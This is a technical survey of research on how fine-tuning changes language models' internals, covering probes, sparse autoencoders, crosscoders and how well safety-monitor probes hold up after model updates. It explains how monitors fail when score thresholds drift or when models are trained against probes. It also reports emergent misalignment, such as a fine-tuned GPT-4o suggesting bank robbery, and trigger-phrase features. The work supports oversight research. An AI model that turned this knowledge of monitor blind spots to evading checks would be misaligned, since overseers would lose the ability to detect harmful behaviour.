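Before fine-tuning, Llama-7B could already track objects much better than chance (about 14%). In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that studies of such tasks mostly find old mechanisms because the model has little left to learn. They instead chose arithmetic tasks on which the pretrained models did badly. When they fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA, the connections in its circuits changed two to three times as much as the components, relative to the original number of each. Fine-tuning seems to have mostly connected existing components in new ways, as in the earlier email model example.

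However, the measure may exaggerate the change. A connection enters or leaves the circuit when its estimated importance crosses a cutoff, so a small shift in importance can count as a change. The researchers also added up changes between successive checkpoints, so a connection that disappeared and later returned counted twice.

Studies of reasoning models provide mixed evidence that fine-tuning creates new components. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found that many attention heads became active in circuits for mathematics problems after training on worked solutions, whereas reinforcement learning added only a few. Switching off some of the new heads in a 1.5-billion-weight model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%. This is a difference of one problem, since that year's two exams had 30 problems in total. In a 7-billion-weight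 model, the same kind of intervention raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The newly active heads also may not have learned new functions, since they may have done the same thing on other text before training.

Luo and colleagues created a clearer need for new structure by replacing all the grammar's rules at one level with newly drawn ones. The model's prediction error rose to about that of a model that had learned only the levels below the change. It then fell in stages as the model learned the changed level and relearned the levels above it, whose rules had not changed. This took much longer than the initial adjustment. The test doesn't show whether the old representations were gone, because it measured only how well the activations matched the new grammar.

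New structure can also exist separately from the old. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on seven geometric tasks involving 5,075 real cities, such as calculating the distance between two cities. The training data contained only city codes and answers, not coordinates, yet a linear probe could recover a world map from the models' activations. Park then fine-tuned the models to add 100 invented cities in the Atlantic.

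A model fine-tuned on data that covered angles could also use the invented cities in the other tasks, while one fine-tuned only on distances could use them only for distances. Park also fine-tuned models on pairs of tasks and tested whether a probe fitted to the original cities could locate the invented ones. The probe's errors were nearly ten times larger when the pair included distances. A model that had seen the invented cities from the start of pretraining placed them as accurately as any others, so their location does not explain the larger errors.

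Park suggests that training on distances stored the new cities in a separate part of the activation space, but does not identify that part. The result still raises a concern for monitoring, because a probe could keep working on what the model already knew and fail on what fine-tuning added. Boursier and Flammarion proved that fine-tuning can add a missing neuron without disturbing the old ones, but in Park's experiment, keeping the old map did not ensure that the model added new information to it.

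### Learning from the prompt instead of the weights

A model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. In-context learning leaves the weights fixed, so comparing it with fine-tuning on the same examples helps show which changes in the activations come from updating the weights.

Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, used both methods to teach Llama3-8B to label pairs of whole numbers below 100 as "Baz" or "Rud" according to which side of a line they fell on. With 200 examples of each label, the two methods reached similar accuracy on new pairs but produced very different activations. After fine-tuning, activations in the middle layers pointed in two opposite directions, one for each label. With in-context learning, activations still varied between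 number pairs in every layer.

The collapse was weaker with LoRA, persisted when the researchers froze the output layer, and grew after accuracy had stopped improving. It also occurred in Qwen3-8B. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) had reported a related difference in question answering. In the first half of the network, in-context learning organized activations by meaning, while fine-tuning mixed different meanings together. In the second half, the fine-tuned activations identified the answers more clearly.

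In-context learning kept more detail, but it was not more reliable in every way. When the examples strictly alternated between the two labels, starting with the first, Llama3-8B continued the alternation instead of using the line that separated the labels, so it gave the first label to every new pair, whatever the numbers were.

The collapse does not necessarily contradict Luo and colleagues' finding that representations survived long after behavior had changed, because the tasks differ. Their fine-tuning task still required the model to identify the hidden symbols, whereas the number task needs only the label once the model has worked out which side of the line a pair is on. Confavreux and colleagues also measured activations only at the last position in the prompt, using cosine similarity. The original numbers could survive at earlier positions, or in components of the activations too small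 to affect that measure much. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) illustrates the second possibility by reporting similarities above 0.96 between activations before and after fine-tuning, even where features from a sparse dictionary had changed substantially. Fitting new probes for the two numbers at each layer and position would show whether fine-tuning had removed them or only made the label more prominent.

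## Tests of old probes on fine-tuned models

To test whether a probe still works after fine-tuning, a researcher can apply the original model's probe unchanged to the fine-tuned model, then train a new probe on the fine-tuned model with the same labelled examples. If only the new probe works, the information is still present but can no longer be read along the direction the original probe uses. If neither works, fine-tuning has removed the information or made it too hard for a linear classifier to recover.

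Many probes first subtract each activation's average over the training examples and divide by its standard deviation. A probe applied unchanged to a fine-tuned model keeps the original model's averages and standard deviations as well as its own coefficients, so a general shift in the activations also shifts its scores.

### Four base models and their successors

Tsatsos used this test on two kinds of fine-tuning. The first was distillation, which trains a model on text written by a stronger one. DeepSeek had distilled its reasoning model R1 into four base models, using about 800,000 examples. The second was instruction tuning, which the base models' developers had used to turn them into chat assistants.

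Tsatsos used XSTest to train the probes to detect harmful requests. XSTest has 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos then scored each probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data, and measured how far fine-tuning rotated the safety direction, which points from the average activations for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones.

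| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUC on base model | Frozen probe on successor | Refitted probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
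| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The frozen probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate set of harmful prompts and benign prompts that sound harmful, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The angle predicted these changes poorly.

The refitted probe still beat the frozen one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. Fine-tuning made safe and unsafe prompts easier to separate, which roughly offset what the frozen probes lost. Small losses are also possible. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval extends to a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that these intervals are too narrow because the training sets overlap.

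To see whether the safety direction had rotated unusually far, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts, and it rotated the direction for prompt length further than the safety direction in every model. The rotation therefore seems to be a general effect of distillation.

A probe might also still work after fine-tuning because it detects particular words, which any fine-tuned model is likely to represent. The best classifier that used only the prompt's text had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the base models' probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B beat the text classifier by only 0.03, so the OR-Bench result is weaker evidence that a representation of harm persisted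 through fine-tuning.

Tsatsos had also tested models trained from the same four base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

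### Why rotation need not reduce accuracy

Suppose activations have two coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The average harmful prompt differs from the average benign prompt by (2, 0), so a probe that uses only the first coordinate has an AUC of 0.92.

If fine-tuning rotates this difference by 30° without changing its length, it becomes (1.73, 1). The gap along the frozen probe's direction shrinks from 2 to 1.73, and AUC falls to 0.89. For round, equally spread classes like these, a frozen probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation that the best refitted probe would achieve, where θ is the angle of rotation. At 30°, that fraction is 87%, so even a rotation this large lowers AUC by only a few hundredths.

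Fine-tuning could instead leave the first coordinate unchanged and add a gap of 1.15 in the second. The difference is now (2, 1.15), which has also turned by 30°, but the frozen probe's AUC stays at 0.92. A refitted probe can use both coordinates and reaches 0.95. Most results in the table resemble this case.

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. If the second coordinate had a spread of 5 instead of 1, the extra gap of 1.15 would barely help any classifier. The safety direction would still have turned by 30°, but the frozen probe would keep 99% of the available separation. This may be why Tsatsos's frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Probes on the chat models did not consistently exceed the predictions, and Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory.

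### Cases in which frozen probes fail

Results for other kinds of information are more mixed. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied questions that chat models usually refuse, such as the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They fitted probes to predict three base models' numerical answers. They then applied these probes to the chat versions and compared the predictions with the answers those versions gave when prompted in ways that avoided a refusal.

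On many questions, the frozen probes did about as well as probes fitted to the chat models. Transfer worked best for countries and was often much worse for political figures and invented names, though the refitted probes also did badly in many of those cases. The chat model may also have given different answers from the base model, so poor transfer does not prove that the coordinates changed. Shrivastava and Holtzman measured correlation, which stays the same if every prediction rises by 10, so a probe could score well even if its predictions were inaccurate.

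Duan's frozen probes often failed after LoRA. Results also differed greatly between the four properties tested. The table pools all the updates, including quantization, and its last column gives the change in the share of positive cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| What the probe detects | Share with AUC loss of 0.05 or more | Median AUC change | Median change in share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
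| Personal data | 57% | −0.089 | −0.067 |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.024 | −0.100 |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −0.014 | −0.117 |
| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | 8% | −0.005 | −0.033 |

Two of the seven fine-tuning runs trained the models to remove personal data from text, which may partly explain why the personal-data probe was the most fragile. Duan also suggests that the models may represent personal data along directions in which activations vary little, which fine-tuning displaces more easily. QLoRA, which trains a LoRA addition on a quantized model, damaged the probes more than LoRA alone and caused large losses in 54% of cases.

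Duan repaired the old probes without new labels by running the same prompts through both models and fitting a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones. The frozen probe then scored the mapped activations. Of the 216 cases tested, 111 needed repair, and the method repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half the lost AUC or bring it above 0.70, but the personal-data probe, which originally scored 0.855, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse.

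Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found a more severe failure in small models with at most 160 million weights. Probes fitted partway through training fell close to chance within 1,500 further steps, with all three random seeds. Dingeto restored their performance with an affine map (a linear map plus an offset) fitted to about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations.

Rotation alone recovered about half the loss. Recovering nearly all of it required further changes, such as stretching, along roughly 16 to 64 directions. Training had therefore changed the geometry of the activations as well as their coordinates, but the information was still there. These figures come from only three pairs of models, two of which were models from different random seeds rather than different points in the same run.

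Another of Dingeto's experiments shows that the information a probe detects does not always survive fine-tuning, and realignment cannot help when it is lost. Dingeto trained a 160-million-weight language model with extra output layers that kept 64 chosen words easy to detect in its activations, then removed those layers and fine-tuned the model on ordinary text. The AUC of even refitted probes fell from 0.98–0.99 to 0.83–0.85 within 250 steps. By step 2,000 it was 0.79–0.81, close to that of a model that had never had the extra layers.

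A map between two models' activations may fit well but still transfer probes poorly. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between models from different families using rotations fitted to 600 unlabelled sentences. More flexible maps matched the activations of such sentences more closely than rotations did but made the probes less accurate, even when fitted to 20,000 sentences. A researcher therefore has to test the realigned probe itself on labelled examples.

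### Truth probes after belief training

Nutter and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents and also tested their frozen truth probes on ordinary true and false statements about cities, translations and numbers. These tests help explain why AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on real and fictional entities in Qwen3-14B. If training had rotated the whole truth direction, the probes should also have failed on ordinary statements.

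The probes mostly kept working on plain statements. For the model trained on documents about an AI with an overly optimistic habit, AUC on these statements fell only from 1.000 to 0.968. This was probably an easy test, since the starting score matches the probe's score on its own training statements. When the same statements appeared in chat format without a system prompt, AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.835 for that model, and to an average of 0.899 across the four trained models. A general change in coordinates therefore seems to explain little of the probe's worse performance on entities in plain text, but it could explain more of it in a conversation.

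AUC fell less in the larger models. For Llama-3.3-70B, average AUC in chat format fell from 0.982 to 0.939. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, AUC on plain statements was 1.000 before and after training, though that comparison covers only one trained model.

### When scores shift past a fixed threshold

AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold, but a deployed monitor's performance does. Suppose a probe gives the invented scores in the first row below and raises an alarm above 5.5. Fine-tuning then changes every score by the same amount.

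| Change | Benign prompts | Harmful prompts | AUC | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 0.94 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| All scores fall by 3 | −2, −1, 0, 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.94 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| All scores rise by 3 | 4, 5, 6, 8 | 7, 9, 10, 11 | 0.94 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

After the probe's scores fall, the monitor catches no harmful prompts, and an operator could wrongly conclude that there are none. The probe still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones as well as before, so lowering the threshold to 2.5 would restore the monitor's original performance.

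Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured such shifts across 16 public updates of language models. They set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of benign prompts on the old model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 combinations of update and dataset, and fell by at least half in one. No AUC changed by more than 0.006.

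Moving a probe from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version caused the largest rise in false alarms, from 1.01% to 15.12%. After a later update of the chat version, the share of harmful prompts caught instead fell from 74% to 37%, while AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the false-alarm rate roughly tripled even though CKA, an index of representational similarity, was at least 0.993 at every layer tested.

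Fine-tuning can shift a probe's scores even when it moves activations almost perpendicular to the probe's direction, if the movement is large enough. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on safety data for 25 steps. The average activation of benign prompts moved by 51 units, where one unit is a coordinate's standard deviation. The cosine between this movement and the probe's direction was 0.041, so the average moved about 2.1 units along that direction. Fine-tuning on general instructions moved the average by 29 units at a cosine of about −0.001, which is only about 0.04 units along the probe's direction.

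Shire and Kim corrected the false-alarm rate by scoring 1,000 stored benign prompts on the updated model and resetting the threshold. In the nine combinations they tested, the average rate returned to within 2% of its target. Resetting the threshold does not restore any ability the probe has lost to separate harmful prompts from benign ones. In the Mistral-7B case with the largest rise in false alarms, the corrected probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% on the old model. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that moving only the threshold raised a frozen probe's mean balanced accuracy from 0.602 to 0.713 (0.5 is chance) but made some cases worse.

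Realigning the activations does not remove the need to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim found that a general linear map preserved AUC in the same nine combinations but left the false-alarm rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine. A rotation left it that far off in six.

The benign prompts used to set a threshold also have to resemble those the monitor will receive. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but on the same base models those thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench.

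### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between Tsatsos and Duan arises because their probes detect different things. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, which also produced the most stable of Duan's four probes. Neither result implies that a personal-data probe would survive distillation, which these studies did not test.

The metric explains another part. Tsatsos judged reuse by AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. At their default threshold, the probes in the same experiment wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's benign but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. A company using the probes at that threshold would notice the change because it would have more false alarms to handle.

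The content of the training data seems to matter more than the number of examples. XSTest probes still worked after DeepSeek's distillation on 800,000 examples, while many probes for other properties worked less well after Duan's much lighter LoRA runs. In Shire and Kim's LoRA experiments, safety data shifted the probe's scores far more than general instructions did over the same number of steps.

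More steps do not always make the shift worse. With one of the safety datasets, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target after 25 steps and 10 times after 100. Step counts also aren't comparable between models. Some of Dingeto's small models were trained for only 3,000 steps in total, so 1,500 more could be a large part of their training, but would be tiny compared with a large model's pretraining.

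Model size may also matter, since old probes failed most completely on the smallest models. But Dingeto's small models were still learning basic structure, while the larger models had finished pretraining. None of these comparisons varied size alone, so they do not show that old probes still work on large models after fine-tuning.

The researchers also read the activations differently. Duan used only the last position in the prompt, Tsatsos averaged the last eight, and Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt or the user's message. Averaging might make a probe more stable, but testing this directly would require comparing averaged and single-position readings within one experiment. Tsatsos's choice of layer is a less likely explanation, because a simpler probe's AUC fell by only 0.030 even at the worst layer.

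### Monitoring a model that is still training

A team that uses probes during training should test them at each checkpoint before relying on them there. Shire and Kim's safety fine-tuning caused large shifts within 25 steps, so a single test at the end of training could miss a long period in which the monitor did not work. The team still needs to test the probes even if a similarity index is unchanged, the rotation is small, or the monitor has raised no alerts.

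The easiest check is to score stored benign prompts and reset the threshold if the false-alarm rate has changed. Benign prompts can't show whether the probe still detects its target, so the team also needs labelled positive examples. If the probe separates positive from benign examples less well than before, the team can realign the new activations with saved ones from the old model, or refit the probe if it has enough labels. After either repair, the team has to set the threshold again and test the probe on examples not used for the repair.

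Duan's results suggest a way to decide what to test first when there are too many probes and layers to test at every checkpoint. Duan trained a model to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before testing the update. When only 30% of cases could be rechecked, its predictions identified up to 38 percentage points more of the large AUC losses than the comparison methods did. However, a probe with a low predicted risk can still fail.

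Whether an old probe still works also depends on the purpose of the training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a frozen probe becomes unreliable when its own score is the training target, although a refitted one still works. If a refitted probe also fails, the team needs another way to monitor that property, because a new threshold or realignment can't recover information that a linear classifier no longer detects.

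## Comparisons of feature dictionaries before and after fine-tuning

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders need no labels. They learn a dictionary of directions from a model's activations, and researchers then work out what each direction represents. Researchers can therefore find changes they didn't think to look for by applying one dictionary to two models or training a joint dictionary on both.

### How the dictionaries work

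To train a sparse autoencoder, a researcher runs a large amount of text through a model and records one layer's activations. For each activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The first line is the encoder, which scores every dictionary entry and sets all but the k highest scores to zero. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each remaining entry's direction by its score and adds the results to rebuild x. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets b and c to bring x̂ as close to x as possible. Because so few entries can be active at once, each tends to specialize in something narrow, such as Python code. Researchers call the entries latents, since an entry need not match anything the model uses. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active at a time.

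A crosscoder takes two models' activations on the same text, computes a single set of scores z, and rebuilds each model's activations with a separate decoder. Each latent therefore has one score per input but two directions, one for each model.

| What fine-tuning did to a feature | Base dictionary applied to the fine-tuned model | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Created it | Larger errors on inputs that contain it, unless old latents can imitate it | A latent with almost no base direction |
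| Removed it | A latent that stops firing | A latent with almost no fine-tuned direction |
| Rotated it | A weaker score, with other latents or errors making up the rest | A latent whose two directions differ |
| Used it more often | The same latent fires on more inputs | No clear sign |

The last row is difficult for a crosscoder because both models share each latent's score on a given input. Suppose the base model has a feature for danger, and after fine-tuning it also fires on polite requests for help with a crime. The crosscoder can't give the danger latent a score of zero in the base model and a high score in the fine-tuned model on those requests. It may instead add a second latent for them, with a direction only in the fine-tuned model, which makes a change in an existing feature look like a new feature.

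### Using a base model's dictionary on its chat version

Researchers first tested whether a base model's feature dictionary also works on a chat model in 2024. They replaced a middle layer's activations in the chat version of Mistral-7B with a dictionary's reconstruction of them and measured the model's prediction loss. The loss was 1.70 with the original activations and 10.37 with the activations set to zero. With the base model's dictionary it was 1.80, which recovers 98.85% of the difference. The chat model's own dictionary recovered 99.01%.

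Both scores look nearly perfect partly because setting a whole layer to zero does so much damage. The base dictionary explained 60.9% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69.2% for the chat model's own dictionary. These figures exclude unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at line breaks and the start of a text. Including them cut the base dictionary's explained variance to 32.2%, although briefly training the dictionary further on the chat model's activations raised it to 65.4%.

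Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B. The base model's dictionary recovered only 25% of the loss on the chat model, while the chat model's own dictionary recovered 99.4%. The two models' weights differed by an unusually large amount, which probably explains the failure.

Galichin and colleagues later tested feature dictionaries on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three layers each. Switching from web text to conversations, still on the base model, raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2% to 3%, so most of the loss came from the change of text rather than from fine-tuning. The Qwen2.5 dictionaries lost very little in either step, which they attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

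### Old latents in new places

One explanation for this success is that chat activations stay close to the base model's. Galichin and colleagues propose another, feature drift, in which the directions in the dictionary stay useful but fine-tuning changes when they fire.

To separate the two explanations, they ran both models on the same web text and kept only the tokens where the models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. The base dictionary's error on the chat activations was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so its reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The active latents also differed, since each model had 100 and the reported overlap implies that roughly 18 to 67 were shared.

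This fits feature drift, but the error test is lenient. If two activations of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is 0.4. A ratio of 0.5 then means an error of 0.2, a fifth of the activation's squared length, which is easily large enough to include a feature the dictionary lacks.

Their case study of refusal is more direct. In the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, they computed the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, which was already known to be a direction that controls refusal. They approximated this direction by combining the 64 latents whose scores rose most on harmful instructions. Removing the approximation from the model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as removing the true direction did. Adding it to the activations on harmless prompts caused refusals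 about half the time. When they chose the latents using the base model's activations instead, removing the resulting approximation cut the share of safe responses only to about 70%, and adding it almost never caused a refusal. Only five latents appeared in both sets of 64.

Old latents can therefore control refusal in the chat model, but it is less clear that refusal consists of them. The approximation's cosine similarity with the true direction was 0.51, which leaves about 74% of the squared length unexplained. A large enough dictionary can also approximate almost any direction this well. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions. Given 65,536 random directions in that space, combining the 64 closest to any target gives a cosine similarity of about 0.49. Galichin and colleagues chose latents by when they fired, not by how close they were to the target, so this isn't an exact baseline.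 Repeating the experiment with a random dictionary would provide one.

Random dictionaries can score close to trained ones on some tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained dictionaries with ones whose decoder directions stayed at random values. The trained dictionaries explained 81% of the variance and the random ones 27%, but the scores were closer, at 0.77 and 0.71, when a classifier could use only the single best latent.

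### When similar activations have different latents

A frozen dictionary can also make a small shift look large. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* fine-tuned an already instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and passed the activations from before and after fine-tuning through the same dictionary of 262,144 latents. After training on 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the latents' scores had a similarity of 0.557. At layer 7, the similarity was 0.996 for the activations and 0.874 for the latents' scores.

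Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.99 because the large first entry dominates. If the dictionary's offset accounts for that entry, the remaining scores change from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and their cosine similarity is 0, so comparing the scores reveals a real change that was hard to see in the raw activations.

But the encoder also sets low scores to zero, so a tiny shift can turn off a latent that was just above its threshold. Comparing fine-tuning with random changes of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from this effect. Because the dictionary stayed frozen, the measurements could describe changes only in terms of the old latents, even if fine-tuning had created new features.

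### Latents that seem specific to chat models

Crosscoders could in principle find new features, and early results seemed to show many. Some latents had decoder vectors close to zero for the base model, which suggested that fine-tuning had introduced them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced many of these latents to how the crosscoder was trained.

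Instead of keeping a fixed number of latents, the original method adds a penalty to the loss. For a latent with score f, the penalty is proportional to

f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where d_base and d_chat are its two directions. This can make a shared feature look new in two ways.

The penalty can erase a weak direction, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the score is 1, and the penalty is 0.3 per unit of length. The best chat length d minimizes (1 − d)² + 0.3d, which gives 0.85. The best base length is zero, because any positive length would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the squared error. The latent therefore appears only in the chat model, even though the concept is present in both.

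The other artifact, latent decoupling, occurs when different latents represent the same concept in the two models. One shared latent with a score of 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that always fire together also have a total penalty of 2, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent during training.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-only latent and found the multiple of its chat contribution that best fitted the base model's activations. They divided this multiple by the one that best fitted the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They ran the same test separately on the crosscoder's reconstructions and its errors to identify which problem was responsible.

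On Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the original method produced 3,176 chat-only latents, and most failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the highest-scoring latents across a batch of text and doesn't penalize length. Using two latents for one concept takes up two of the limited places, so training favors a single shared latent. Most of the chat-only latents from this version passed. They included latents for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings.

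These latents also affected behavior. Minder and colleagues put the base model's activations into the chat model, added selected latents, and measured how much this closed the gap with the chat model's normal output. Early in the response, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked latents closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. Adding every latent in the dictionary closed 78%. Over whole responses, though, the crosscoder's reconstruction errors accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as its latents did.

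The correction removes many false positives, but it doesn't show that the remaining latents are new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a newly learned latent from an old one that now fires in different places. About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, where an old feature could easily have acquired a new use.

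### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains that fine-tuning on a narrow subject produces small, rare changes. Common shared features reduce the reconstruction error more, so they take up the dictionary's limited number of features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes the same bias against features found in only one model.

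Kassem and colleagues reserved 80% of the dictionary for differences between the base and fine-tuned models, and added a loss for predicting the fine-tuned activation minus the base activation from the reserved latents alone. In ten narrowly fine-tuned models, they found latents that strengthened or weakened the trained behavior when they added or subtracted them. The method performed about as well as a much simpler one that uses no dictionary.

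That simpler method comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, fine-tuned to treat false facts as true, give bad advice, express a love of cats or hide a secret word. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then converted these average differences into related words, and also added the differences to the model's activations as it generated text.

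The differences showed what the model had been trained on. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and the altered model mentioned baking in answers to unrelated questions. An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad subject of fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, agents did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

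The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training example concerns baking, a constant push towards baking lowers the loss. Replacing activations along the trace with the base model's values made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, and better on ordinary text in two of them. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text during fine-tuning weakened the traces until the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. It also made some models worse at learning the false facts. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so results from narrowly trained models may not apply to ordinary chat models.

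A shift like this is easy to miss with other measures, because moving every activation by the same vector changes neither CKA nor a frozen probe's AUC. But we can't tell from the shift whether fine-tuning created a feature, because the base model could already have had a direction for baking.

### A persona already in the dictionary

Research on emergent misalignment provides the clearest example of a feature that existed before fine-tuning and plays a larger role afterward. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it malicious in general. For example, after fine-tuning on incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

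In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations for part of its pretraining data. They applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that might bring out malicious answers. They ranked the latents by how much their average scores rose, then tested the top 1,000 by adding their directions to the original model's activations.

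The strongest of these latents activates mainly on toxic speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made them behave better. The rise in the latent's score also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

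They suggest that pretraining teaches the model many characters, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model begins to do so too. The latent's score rose substantially when 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code.

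The dictionary predates the fine-tuning, so the bad advice cannot have created its latent. This is strong evidence that an existing feature accounts for much of the change. It doesn't rule out new features, because the researchers ranked only latents already in the dictionary. No single latent reproduced the full pattern of misbehavior in any fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues note that their fine-tuning was brief and that longer training might require crosscoders.

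### Why a good reconstruction does not show fixed features

Suppose a base dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and fine-tuning creates a feature along (0.71, 0.71). The dictionary reconstructs the new feature perfectly by activating both latents. A researcher would see two old features firing together and might not realize that later layers now use the combination as a single feature. The same problem came up earlier with the email model.

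Even if the dictionary can't express a new feature, the average error may barely change. A feature that appears in one token in 10,000 and makes up a tenth of the variance in those activations adds only about 0.001 percentage points to the unexplained variance. Yet that feature could be what makes the model respond to a secret trigger phrase. To find it, a researcher has to examine the errors on particular inputs rather than the average.

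Good reconstruction can also hide a loss of useful latents. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models for five rounds, each time on text written by the previous version, and compared them with models trained on the same amount of real text. In Pythia-160M, the original dictionary did steadily worse on the models trained on their own text. Training the dictionary further mostly restored its reconstructions. Classifiers that used every latent also recovered, but those limited to the best few did not. The information had spread over more latents. In Gemma-2-2B, the results varied by layer.

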